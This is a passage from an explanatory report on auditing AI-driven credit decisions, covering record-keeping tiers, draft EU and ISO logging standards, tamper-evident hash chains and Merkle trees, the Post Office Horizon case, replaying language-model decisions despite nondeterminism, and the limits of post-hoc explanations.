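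A card network that approves 10,000 payments a second would generate 8.6 terabytes of data a day if it kept a full 10 KB record of each decision, compared with 432 GB for lightweight records. Solozobov thinks keeping full records of every decision becomes infeasible above about 100,000 decisions a second, even with the fastest methods he reviewed.

A company with that much traffic has to choose the tier before it knows which decisions were wrong. If it uses a risk or confidence score to choose, an error in the score can also prevent the evidence of that error from being stored. The refused applicant's inputs seemed complete, no alert went off, and her risk estimate was above the limit. A lender that kept full records only for borderline or low-confidence cases would have stored a few hundred bytes about her, including the refusal, the time, and the fact that nobody overrode it, but not her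 income.

Basing the tier on something the model does not calculate is safer. The lender could keep full records of every refusal, whatever the score, and of a random sample of approvals. A supervisor can then compare the refusals with the approvals, and random selection catches faults nobody predicted. If the income software misreads one application in a hundred, a random sample of 500 will contain about five of the misread ones. Every record in the schema also includes its tier, so an auditor can tell a deliberately short record from an incomplete one.

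### Two draft standards

Standards may eventually settle some of these choices for high-risk systems. ISO/IEC 24970 is a draft international standard on AI logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard that refers to it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act.

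Under ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft that national bodies voted on until February 2026, companies choose which events to log based on risk. They must justify their choice in the technical documentation and specify how the system handles failures, such as a full log. A log entry can include a time, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity level. Events in ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight trigger logging.

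VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, indicates that the required information is mostly about errors: error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. The standard does not require a fixed format, so a company could use the Decision Event Schema to meet it. But the income software did not report an error when it missed the €800. Unless the lender's designers had listed "regular payment left unclassified" as an event to log, an error log for that day would show nothing unusual. According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

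The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has a similar gap. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability of an authority or the provider to use the logs to verify that the system conforms to the version placed on the market and stays within its intended purpose. The lender's system met both conditions when it refused the applicant, so the lender could satisfy this definition and still be unable to say where her income figure came from. Another provision may help more. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify and attribute it. That requirement depends on the kind of harm, not on a score for each decision.

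Neither standard was final in early December 2026. The European standards bodies had adopted special measures in October 2025 to have the main AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They approved the first one, on quality management, in June 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports. The logging standards are further behind:

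| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest known stage | Final draft, reached by June 2026 | Sent out for comment on 28 May 2026 |
| Forecast publication | 14 June 2027 (European edition) | 30 May 2027 |

The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists the standard as a final draft. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists the German edition as a project.

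The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after a standard is published, the Commission reviews it and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act only after that citation. Even if both standards appear on time, less than six months will remain before the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, so the lender cannot wait for the standards.

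### A test with six audit questions

Evidence that detailed records help auditors is still limited. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, compared decision records with admission logs. Brain API is software that receives a goal, discards the options that break a policy, ranks the rest and selects one. It stores all of this as a decision record. An admission log is written by a checker that accepts or rejects one proposal at a time. Both systems handled published policies for Kubernetes, which runs software across many computers.

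Chernov asked whether someone could answer six questions from each record alone:

| Question | Decision record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an acceptable alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can someone derive the decision again and check it? | Yes | No |

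The score of six to two is less impressive than it looks, because Chernov chose the questions. Three of the four questions that the log fails are about choosing among several options, but an admission checker only ever receives one option. The result is therefore largely due to the two systems' different functions.

The questions were also fairly easy. Chernov's design calls for seven kinds of content in each record. The prototype stored three in full and three in part, and left out the seventh, the circumstances at the time of the decision. These records were still enough to answer all six questions, none of which asks whether the inputs were correct.

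For the last question, Chernov compared the option the system selected with the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy check. The two options matched in all ten decisions tested, which shows only that the records are consistent. The same check on the refused applicant's record would compare 6.8% with the 6% limit and confirm the refusal.

Chernov found that the first version of Brain API's rule language could express only 3 of the 49 Kubernetes policies, because it compared one field with one value. Most real policies apply to every item in a list, such as every program a customer wants to run. After Chernov extended the language, it covered 28. A decision record with a single field for "employer" has the same weakness, because it can't hold a second job. Before finalizing the record's format, the lender should test it on a few hundred old applications, including difficult ones.

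### What the record leaves out about the model

When a system decides a case using handwritten rules, a full record can contain the entire reasoning: the value, the rule and the result. When it uses a machine-learning model, the record can identify the model, its version, its inputs and its estimate, but it doesn't show how the model combined the inputs.

This did not matter for the refused applicant, because the mistake was in an input. But suppose the lender had recorded her income correctly as €1,900, and the model had still put her risk at 6.8%. The record would not show whether her debts, her two part-time jobs or something else had raised the estimate. Solozobov accepts that his schema is not enough to give people the "meaningful information" about a model's logic that the GDPR requires, and that companies need separate explanation methods. Those methods still need the exact inputs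 from the record.

### Evidence and personal data

The exact inputs are also the most sensitive part of the record. The GDPR requires companies to limit personal data to what they need, and the lender would be storing the incomes, debts and employers of 10,000 applicants a day.

By default, the schema replaces personal values with hashes, which are short codes calculated from the values. The same value always produces the same code, and there is no practical way to calculate the value from the code. Solozobov says this satisfies the GDPR's rule on data minimisation, but that claim is too strong for values that someone can guess, because they can hash each guess and compare the codes.

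A monthly income in whole euros below €20,000 has only 20,000 possible values, so an ordinary laptop can hash all of them in less than a second and find the one that matches the stored code. Dates of birth are hardly safer, since a century contains about 36,500 days. If the lender combines each value with a secret key before hashing it, outsiders without the key can no longer test guesses. The lender still can, so the codes remain personal data for the lender.

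Hashing also defeats much of the purpose of the record. An auditor who already has the figure of €1,100 can confirm that the system used it, but otherwise she cannot read the figure from the hash or notice that €800 is missing. Solozobov acknowledges this and recommends encryption for inputs that auditors may need to read.

The lender can encrypt each applicant's data with its own key and release the key only to authorised people. To erase an applicant's data later, it deletes the key. Her income and payments become unreadable, while the outcome, the rule version and the time remain readable. This works only if no copy of the key remains in a backup. Before deleting the key, the lender should complete any comparison of similar applicants and keep only the totals, because it cannot make the comparison afterwards. A legal hold on a disputed case must also cover the key.

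The schema also protects staff by identifying reviewers only by pseudonym, which is enough for most audits. However, the lender must keep a separate, restricted list that links the pseudonyms to names, or nobody will be able to establish who approved a particular loan.

The lender can also store less data. To check an income figure, an auditor needs the date, amount and payer of each regular payment into the account. She rarely needs one-off payments, such as a birthday gift from a relative, or the messages attached to payments, which may mention an illness or a trade union. The lender should select the regular payments with a simple rule, such as keeping all payments from any payer who appears at least twice in three months, rather than with the income software, which would discard any wages it had failed to recognise.

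## Making records hard to alter unnoticed

The lender holds almost every record that an auditor would use to judge it. A manager who hears about the missing wage before the auditor does has a motive to tidy the file, and a database administrator has the means. So does an intruder with the administrator's password. These people could corrupt the evidence in five ways:

- They could edit a record, for example by removing the unclassified €800 from the applicant's income record.
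- They could delete the record.
- They could insert a record late, such as a reviewer's check dated 10 March that someone wrote in April.
- They could avoid making a record at all, by running a script that bypasses the log.
- They could record something false from the start.

Cryptography can expose the first three if someone outside the lender holds a small piece of evidence. It helps much less with the last two. Records are tamper-evident if someone can detect a later change to them, even if nothing prevented the change.

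### Hash chains

The basic tool is the hash, the short code that the Decision Event Schema uses to conceal personal values. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input, from one word to a whole database, into a 32-byte code. Changing one digit of the input produces a very different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. An auditor who keeps only a file's hash can therefore tell later whether the file has changed.

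Separate hashes would not reveal a deletion, because an administrator could remove a record together with its hash. A hash chain links each record to the one before it:

h(i) = H(record(i), h(i−1))

H is the hash function, record(i) is the current record and h(i−1) is the previous record's hash. The table applies the formula to three of the applicant's records, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

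| Record | Stored hash | Hash after someone edits record 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Income: €1,100 wages, €800 unclassified | a41f | 58d3 |
| 2. Decision: risk 6.8%, refuse | 7c09 | b116 |
| 3. Notice: reason 07 | e2b6 | 09fa |

Suppose an administrator removes the €800 from record 1. The record's contents now produce the hash 58d3, which doesn't match the stored a41f. If he replaces a41f with 58d3, record 2's hash no longer matches, because the software calculated it partly from a41f. To hide the edit, he has to recalculate the hash of every later record.

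Two programs may write the same fields in a different order and so produce different hashes for the same information. Solozobov's schema avoids this by putting each record into a standard form before hashing it. The lender should also hash the encrypted version of personal data. It can then erase an applicant's data by deleting her encryption key, without breaking the chain.

The administrator of a hash chain can alter a record and then rebuild the chain so that it contains no inconsistency. Five million records of 10 KB each come to about 50 GB, which an ordinary laptop can hash in minutes. The administrator can also delete the newest records, and the shorter chain will still be valid.

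In a design that Schneier and Kelsey published in 1999, the system protects each entry with a secret key, then derives a new key from the old one and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over on Friday cannot forge Thursday's entries because Thursday's keys no longer exist. But Solozobov points out that the intruder can still delete entries or add false ones from Friday onwards.

This also assumes that the operator is honest. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service for its cloud customers, which uses hashes to protect logs but relies on Amazon to run the service honestly. That assumption fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute, as the lender is in every dispute about its own refusals.

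### Giving the latest hash to an outsider

If the lender had sent the hash e2b6 to its outside auditor on the evening of 10 March, a rebuilt chain ending in 09fa would not match it. Sending one hash a day takes less than 12 KB a year and reveals nothing about any applicant.

The lender could also sign its records digitally with a secret key, and anyone could check the signatures with the matching public key. A signature makes it hard for the lender to disown a record later, but the lender can still alter a record and sign the new version.

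A trusted timestamp comes from an outside party. Under the standard RFC 3161, a timestamp authority receives a hash, adds the time and signs the two together. If a reviewer's check is dated 10 March but its timestamp is from April, an auditor will notice. However, the lender could get two versions of a record timestamped on the same day and later produce whichever suited it.

Putting the hashes in a public log makes this harder, because both versions would leave a trace. Certificate Transparency does this for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Agent Flight Recorder* objects that timestamp services and public logs still depend on a designated authority or group of operators, so it deposits its hashes on a blockchain instead. This dependence seems a minor problem for the lender, since a cover-up would require the outsider's help. Depositing the hash with two unrelated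 outsiders would reduce the risk further.

The timing of deposits matters more, because an edit made before a deposit goes undetected. Daily deposits leave a gap of up to 24 hours, and hourly deposits leave a gap of up to an hour. Finding a mismatch also doesn't restore the original record, so the lender needs a second copy of the records that its own administrators cannot change.

### Checking one record with a Merkle tree

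With a simple chain, an auditor checking the applicant's record against that evening's hash has to work through every record that came after hers. A Merkle tree shortens this check considerably. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root, which the lender deposits.

With four records, the root is H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4)), where h1 to h4 are the hashes of the individual records. To show that record 1 belongs to the tree, which is called a proof of inclusion, the lender supplies the record, h2 and the combined hash of h3 and h4. The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with the deposited one.

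Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Thirteen levels hold 8,192 records and fourteen hold 16,384, so a proof for one of 10,000 records needs about 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. A proof for one of the lender's 3.65 million applications in a year needs 22 hashes, or 704 bytes.

*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes two extensions. Crosby and Wallach's history tree (2009) adds a short proof that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. A later design by Hartung lets the log's owner disclose an excerpt that others can verify. The lender could then give a court the refused applicant's records, with proof that they are original, and keep the other applicants' files private.

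### How fast the methods are

Solozobov collected speeds from published studies of five methods and estimated how fast each would process his own, larger records. The table's second column contains measurements, and the last two contain his estimates. All figures are records or transactions per second.

| Method | Measured in the original study | Estimate for lightweight records | Estimate for full records |
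|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | About 130 | 25–65 | 3–13 |
| Merkle tree | 12,000 in bursts | 3,000–6,000 | 300–1,000 |
| Hash tree indexed by time | About 700,000 | 150,000–350,000 | 15,000–70,000 |
| Permissioned blockchain | 3,000–3,500 | 1,000–2,000 | 100–300 |
| Secure hardware | Over 1,000,000 | 200,000–500,000 | 20,000–100,000 |

The measurements are hard to compare because the studies used different machines and different records. The slowest figure, a median of 2.24 milliseconds for the hash chain, covers the whole process of authorising an AI agent's action. The hashing itself took less than one millisecond.

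The estimates are weaker still, because Solozobov assumed that lightweight records would cut each speed by a factor of two to five and full records by a factor of ten to fifty, and has not tested either assumption. He also acknowledges that the estimates for the hash chain partly count the slowdown from larger records twice.

The lender needs to save only about 1.4 records a second, less than half the lowest estimate in the table, so none of this matters much to it. It can choose a method based on whom an auditor would have to trust.

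A permissioned blockchain is a database that several known organisations keep jointly, adding entries only when enough of them agree. It offers good protection if the lender's supervisor and some rival banks each run a copy, but very little if the lender runs all the copies. Waiting for agreement slows every entry, and each copy has to store the full history. Permanent entries conflict with the right to have personal data erased, so personal data has to stay outside the blockchain.

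Secure hardware seals records inside a protected part of the processor. In the study Solozobov cites, this slowed demanding workloads by only 2–7%. The processor also has a counter that cannot run backwards, which helps reveal whether someone has restored an old version of the log. But the counter wears out after about a million uses, which would take 100 days if the lender advanced it once per decision. A Merkle tree with regular outside deposits would suit the lender better than either.

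### Whether the AI Act requires any of this

Solozobov says that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires tamper resistance and that the hash chain in his shortest records satisfies it. The wording he quotes requires only that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The retention rules in Articles 19 and 26 do not mention tampering either.

The closest provision is probably Article 15, on cybersecurity, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. This would cover some intruders, but it does not clearly cover a manager who edits the lender's own logs. The lender still has good reason to make its logs tamper-evident, because an authority may give little weight to records that the lender could have rewritten. But it should not accept a vendor's assurance that Article 12 requires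 a hash chain.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

A lender may be willing to prove that it followed its rules but not to publish them. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposes using two cryptographic tools to prove this without revealing the rules.

In a cryptographic commitment, the lender combines its rules with a long random number and publishes the hash of the combination before deciding any cases. This fixes the rules without revealing them. The random number prevents outsiders from finding the refusal limit by hashing guesses. If a court later orders disclosure, the lender hands over the rules and the number, and the court can check them against the published hash.

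The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For the refused applicant, the statement could be that the committed model, applied to the committed inputs, gives a risk above the committed limit. Software translates the calculation into a long list of equations, and the proof shows that the lender knows hidden numbers that satisfy all of them. The applicant then knows that the lender used the rules it had fixed in advance. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, which even unfair rules can satisfy.

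*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) extends the idea from single decisions to audits. A company commits to its training data and its model, and proves that it trained the model on that data. An auditor can then request a test, and the company returns the result with a proof that it ran the test correctly. The model's general design becomes public, but its learned values stay secret. The researchers demonstrated this on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems.

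The main drawback is computing time, which grows with the size of the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 KB. If the lender used a model of that size to read bank statements, proving 10,000 readings a day could require about 100 machines like the one used there, running all day. Ordinary credit models are far smaller, and the methods have been improving quickly. *OATH* (2024), a method for proving that a model treats groups equally, ran 1,343 times faster on neural networks than earlier work.

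The lender's supervisor needs such proofs less because it can demand the data. They would be more useful to researchers or consumer groups, who usually have no right to see it. A proof also shows only what someone asked the lender to prove. An auditor reading through income records might notice the €800 payment, but a proof that the lender followed its rules would give her no reason to look.

### Horizon and the people with privileged access

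The most serious British example of misplaced trust in computer records is Horizon, the Fujitsu-run accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster, the self-employed branch manager, and often brought a private prosecution. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* reports that courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year between 1991 and the year before Horizon. It reports a 766% increase afterwards, which would mean about 52 a year.

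In December 2019, the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. Some inserted transactions could look as if the subpostmaster had made them. Until 2015, the logs for Fujitsu's most powerful accounts recorded only that a user had logged on or off, so nobody could use them to establish whether Fujitsu had changed a particular branch's figures.

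The lender's database administrators, its engineers with emergency access and its software vendor have similar power. The lender should therefore log every command they run and the reason for it. The log should go immediately to a store that these people cannot change, and its hashes should be included in the outside deposit. Someone from another team should also read the log. If an administrator opens the refused applicant's income record in April, the auditor can see who it was and what changed.

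The public inquiry into Horizon has published only the first of six volumes. It found that the Post Office's leaders should have known about the faults but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). The inquiry's chair wrote on 8 July 2026 that the other volumes were still some months from completion (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

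### Whether courts should presume that computers work

English law made it easier for the Post Office to rely on Horizon. Until 1999, anyone who used computer evidence in a criminal case had to prove that the computer had been working properly. When the Law Commission consulted on abolishing this rule in 1995, the Post Office supported abolition, calling the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Courts in England and Wales now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

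Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable* says that the threshold for challenging the presumption is low, and that after a successful challenge the party relying on the record has to prove that its source is reliable. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that in practice a defendant without access to the system is unlikely to have the necessary evidence. The Horizon cases support this. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* notes that earlier challenges failed and that the faults came to light only when subpostmasters sued as a group. The financial risk had deterred others from suing.

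The government asked for evidence on reform in January 2025. In March 2026, the House of Lords debated an amendment to abolish the presumption (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if they were satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, said the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. Baroness Chakrabarti then withdrew the amendment, which left the presumption in place. Lord Keen complained in the same debate that the call for evidence had closed almost a year earlier.

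The case for the presumption is that almost every trial now involves computer records, and proving that each computer worked would take too long. But the amendment largely met this objection by admitting unchallenged evidence without this proof. Arbuthnot also cited a letter from the minister saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He said these requirements had not stopped courts there from functioning. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), a US judicial committee reviewed Rule 707, a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence, in May 2026.

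According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how people harmed by a computer error could argue their case without proper access to the system. New rules of evidence will not solve this problem by themselves. The refused applicant would face it too. The lender could help by giving her the income record, its proof of inclusion, and the log of everyone who had changed it. None of these documents would show that the income software works, so a court should still require evidence that it does.

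### Complete and true when written

Hashes would not have prevented the Horizon convictions. Errors in the software produced false shortfalls, and a hash chain would have preserved those false figures and might have made them more convincing in court.

The refused applicant's record has the same weakness. A deposited hash can prove that the lender had recorded her income as €1,100 by the evening of 10 March, but not that the figure was correct.

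A hash also cannot protect a record that never entered the log. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that a software fault at the courts service of England and Wales caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or to appear lost. If such a fault loses or overwrites a record before the software hashes it, the chain will still look complete. Numbering the records would not reveal that one is missing if the software never created it, because it would never have received a number.

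The lender can reduce this risk by giving each applicant a receipt with her case number and a hash of what she entered, as soon as she submits the form. If the lender later has no matching record, she can prove that one is missing. Checking whether a record is true requires comparing it with a source the lender does not control. In this case, a few months of the applicant's bank statements would be enough.

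## Re-running and explaining a past decision

Even if nobody has altered a record, an auditor may want to check that the recorded inputs lead to the recorded result. She can replay the decision, which means running it again with the same inputs and the same versions of the model and rule. If the lender's system refuses the applicant again with the same 6.8% estimate, she has good evidence that the stored inputs, model and rule produced the refusal, but she still doesn't know why the estimate was so high.

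### What a replay needs

The lender has to keep everything that could change the result:

| What to keep | For the refused applicant | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learned in training | Model 3.4 | A retrained model gives a different estimate |
| Code, software libraries and type of hardware | The programs that turn bank data into inputs | A newer library rounds or sorts differently |
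| Settings | Configuration 118 | A changed default alters the output |
| Input snapshot | Her form and bank payments as they arrived | Later corrections replace the original data |
| Rule versions | Rule set 41 | The replay applies today's limit |
| Retrieved documents | Any policy text that a language model looked up | The model receives the current policy |
| Outside data | The credit agency's file of 10 March | The agency has since updated the file |
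| Date and time | 10 March 2026, 09:14 | "The last three months" covers the wrong months |

The date is an easy input to forget when re-running a past decision. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that rebuilds an AI agent's past state from its log. The software's strict replay mode fails if any component reads the computer's clock, and reports which event was responsible. A more permissive mode allows the same fault.

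Some things cannot go into the archive. *Proof of Execution* (2026) distinguishes calculations that always give the same result, which the lender can simply repeat, from outside material that it can save and reuse, such as the credit agency's file. The lender cannot replay anything that varies and that nobody captured. It should sort its components into these three groups before an auditor asks, because a supplier's software often turns out to be in the last one.

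The replay should also run in a separate copy of the system. Otherwise it could send the applicant a second refusal or make a new enquiry at the credit agency.

### Replaying the refusal

Suppose the auditor replays the case on 15 June, starting from the recorded income of €1,100. Model 3.4 again estimates a 6.8% risk, and rule set 41 again returns a refusal. This makes a faulty rule or an invented estimate unlikely, but it doesn't test the income figure, because the replay uses it as an input.

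She therefore goes back one step and sends the stored bank payments to the vendor's income software. If the software has not changed, it again counts €1,100 and leaves the €800 unclassified, so the replay matches the original result exactly and repeats the error.

Now suppose the vendor improved the software in April but left the version number at 5.2. This time the software counts both wages and returns €1,900. The model estimates 4.9%, and the rules send the application to a reviewer. The replay fails even though the lender has kept everything it could. From the mismatch alone, the auditor can't tell whether the vendor changed its software, someone at the lender altered the record, or the software gives different answers for the same input.

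The hash that the lender deposited in March can show whether anyone altered the record afterwards. The lender could detect vendor updates by sending the vendor the same 200 invented bank statements every night and comparing the answers with the previous night's. A sudden change would show roughly when the update happened. The lender could then run earlier refusals through the improved software to find other applicants with missing wages.

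Software faults can also change outputs. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites an incident that Anthropic reported in September 2025, in which an incorrectly compiled program caused random anomalies in the output of its model Claude. The fault affected only certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together).

### Why a language model's answer can change

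Batch size can affect whether a re-run reproduces a past decision, even when the system is working correctly. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output.

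Re-running a language model on the same input often produces different text, even when the model always picks the most probable token, because computers round numbers. Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the steps. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. On a typical server, the order in which the software adds numbers depends on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server at the time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

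In September 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines measured the effect by asking a model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers changed the software to always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

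The fix slows the server down. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. A lender could accept the slowdown on its own servers. If it rents a model from a vendor, though, it depends on the vendor to apply the fix.

Khatchadourian and Franco recommend small models for regulated work, based on their tests on financial tasks. At temperature zero, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs in every run, while a model with 120 billion parameters did so in only 12.5% of runs. With only 16 runs per condition, the large model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%. The Thinking Machines model was almost twice as large and became fully repeatable, which suggests that the serving software matters more than size.

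Rounding differences rarely change an ordinary credit model's decision. They might turn 6.8% into 6.8000001%, which matters only for an applicant who is almost exactly at the limit.

### Replaying the answers instead of the model

One solution is to store every response from the language model and reuse it in the replay. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists four conditions under which this works:

- The task, starting state, code and settings stay the same.
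- The software around the model always reacts in the same way to the same input.
- The log contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling choice that affected the outcome.
- The replay reuses a stored response only after checking that the request and its place in the sequence match the original.

This kind of replay works even if the model's outputs vary between runs, because it takes the original outputs from the log instead of running the model again. The model's part therefore matches automatically, and the method tests only the software around the model. An auditor whose client advertises "deterministic replay" should ask whether the model actually ran again.

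If it did, she also needs to know what the lender compared. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented financial cases. On average, 94–95% of a case's runs reached the most common decision for that case, but only 45–52% followed the most common path, meaning the same tool calls in the same order with the same inputs and results. With three runs the lowest possible score is 33%, so the paths agreed rather little.

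In one case, the Claude agent made the same four kinds of tool call in all three runs and passed the case to a person each time. In two runs, its search for earlier cases found a record of 50, but in the other it used a slightly different search term and found none, so it made the same decision on different evidence. For a lender, this could mean that one refusal rests on an applicant's full payment history and another on an empty search.

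Agreement between runs also can't reveal gaps in the records. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs, and the runs still agreed perfectly, since all the records had the same gap. A comparison with a separate log, written as each tool finished, detected all 48 deletions.

### Reporting the spread

When an exact replay is impossible, the lender can run the case many times and report how often each result appears. Suppose a language model reads the applicant's bank statements 100 times and returns €1,100 in 93 runs and €1,900 in seven. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of the higher figure is then about 3% to 14%.

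Re-running the decision doesn't prove what happened on 10 March, so the auditor still needs the stored output. But the spread of results shows that, on identical evidence, chance determines whether the lender refuses this applicant or sends her to a reviewer.

A report on re-run tests should give the number of runs, because a vendor could make its system look more consistent by running it fewer times. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, calculates that if a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree in 73% of tests (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs will all agree in only 43%.

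The lender must also decide how to handle failed runs. In some of Khatchadourian's older tests, the software recorded a default decision whenever it could not find a valid one in the model's output, and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from real answers. These defaults can make a system look steadier than it is. Similarly, if an agent asks for information that the lender did not store, the software should record a mismatch instead of supplying the next answer on the list.

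Repeated runs can also help find the step that caused a bad outcome. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) keeps the early steps of an agent's run as they were, lets the model redo one step and everything after it, and measures how often the outcome changes. An irrelevant early step can appear to matter, because redoing it also redoes the decisive step later. Shah therefore chooses the last step where redoing it still clearly changes the outcome. So far, Shah has tested the method only on artificial examples with a known cause.

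### Three meanings of "explanation"

After a replay, the applicant may still ask why the lender refused her. People use "explanation" for three different answers:

| Meaning | Example for this applicant | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The reason given to the person | "Income" | The figure and its source |
| A statistical account of the model | Income raised her estimated risk more than any other input | Errors made before the data reached the model |
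| The recorded path through the process | The software left €800 unclassified, so it recorded an income of €1,100. The model estimated 6.8%, and the rule refused. | How the model combined the inputs |

All three can be accurate, but only the recorded path leads directly to the missing wage. "Explainability" software usually provides the statistical account, so a lender that buys it should not assume it covers the other two.

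### From a score to a reason

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on the US Regulation B, describes two acceptable ways for a lender to derive the principal reasons for a refusal from an applicant's score. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants.

Suppose an American lender also missed the same applicant's second wage and refused her under a simple points system that requires at least 140 points to pass.

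| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Gap | Average, all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 22 | 36 | −14 | 42 | −20 |
| Existing debts | 35 | 38 | −3 | 46 | −11 |
| Time in current job | 18 | 26 | −8 | 43 | −25 |
| Payment history | 45 | 42 | +3 | 54 | −9 |
| Total | 120 | 142 | −22 | 185 | −65 |

The applicant's largest gap is in income when she is compared with people who barely passed, but in time in her current job when she is compared with all applicants. The lender can therefore list either factor first. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but it forbids the lender to omit a principal one and suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

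The choice could affect what she does next. If her full income would have earned 44 points instead of 22, she would have scored 142 and passed. She might check the income figure if the notice gives income as the main reason, but wait a year and apply again if it gives time in her current job. Even a notice that names income may not be enough, because the commentary lets the lender name a factor without saying how or why it counted against her. In the EU, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires more detail.

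If an application scores in a middle band and a human reviewer then refuses it, the CFPB commentary requires the notice to give reasons from both the score and the reviewer's assessment. The lender's software therefore cannot write the notice from the score alone.

### When the explainer has an interest in the result

In a points system, anyone can calculate how much each input affected the score. A complex machine-learning model has no separate points for each input, so lenders use other methods to estimate what mattered. SHAP, which is widely used, divides the model's estimate among the inputs by comparing the applicant with a reference group. LIME makes many slight changes to the applicant's data and fits a simple model to the results. A counterfactual explanation looks for a small change that would have reversed the outcome, such as a higher income.

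*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations generated after a decision do not work when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests. For example, a refused loan applicant wants an explanation she can use to contest the decision, while the lender would prefer one she cannot contest. For a complex model, there is no unique way to calculate how much each input contributed to the decision, so the lender can choose among several plausible explanations.

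According to Bordt and colleagues, an explanation depends on the choice of method and settings, the exact shape of the model and, in some methods, the choice of reference group. They applied four methods to the same person, model and data. One attributed the prediction mainly to the first of twelve inputs, and another mainly to the ninth. An outsider who receives only one of these explanations cannot know that the others exist. An examiner with enough access to test an explanation properly could usually learn more by testing the decisions themselves.

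Bordt and colleagues accept that these methods can be useful when everyone wants the same thing, for example when engineers are looking for faults in their own model. They conclude that where society is unwilling to give the operator any discretion, it should forbid complex models and require ones that people can interpret directly.

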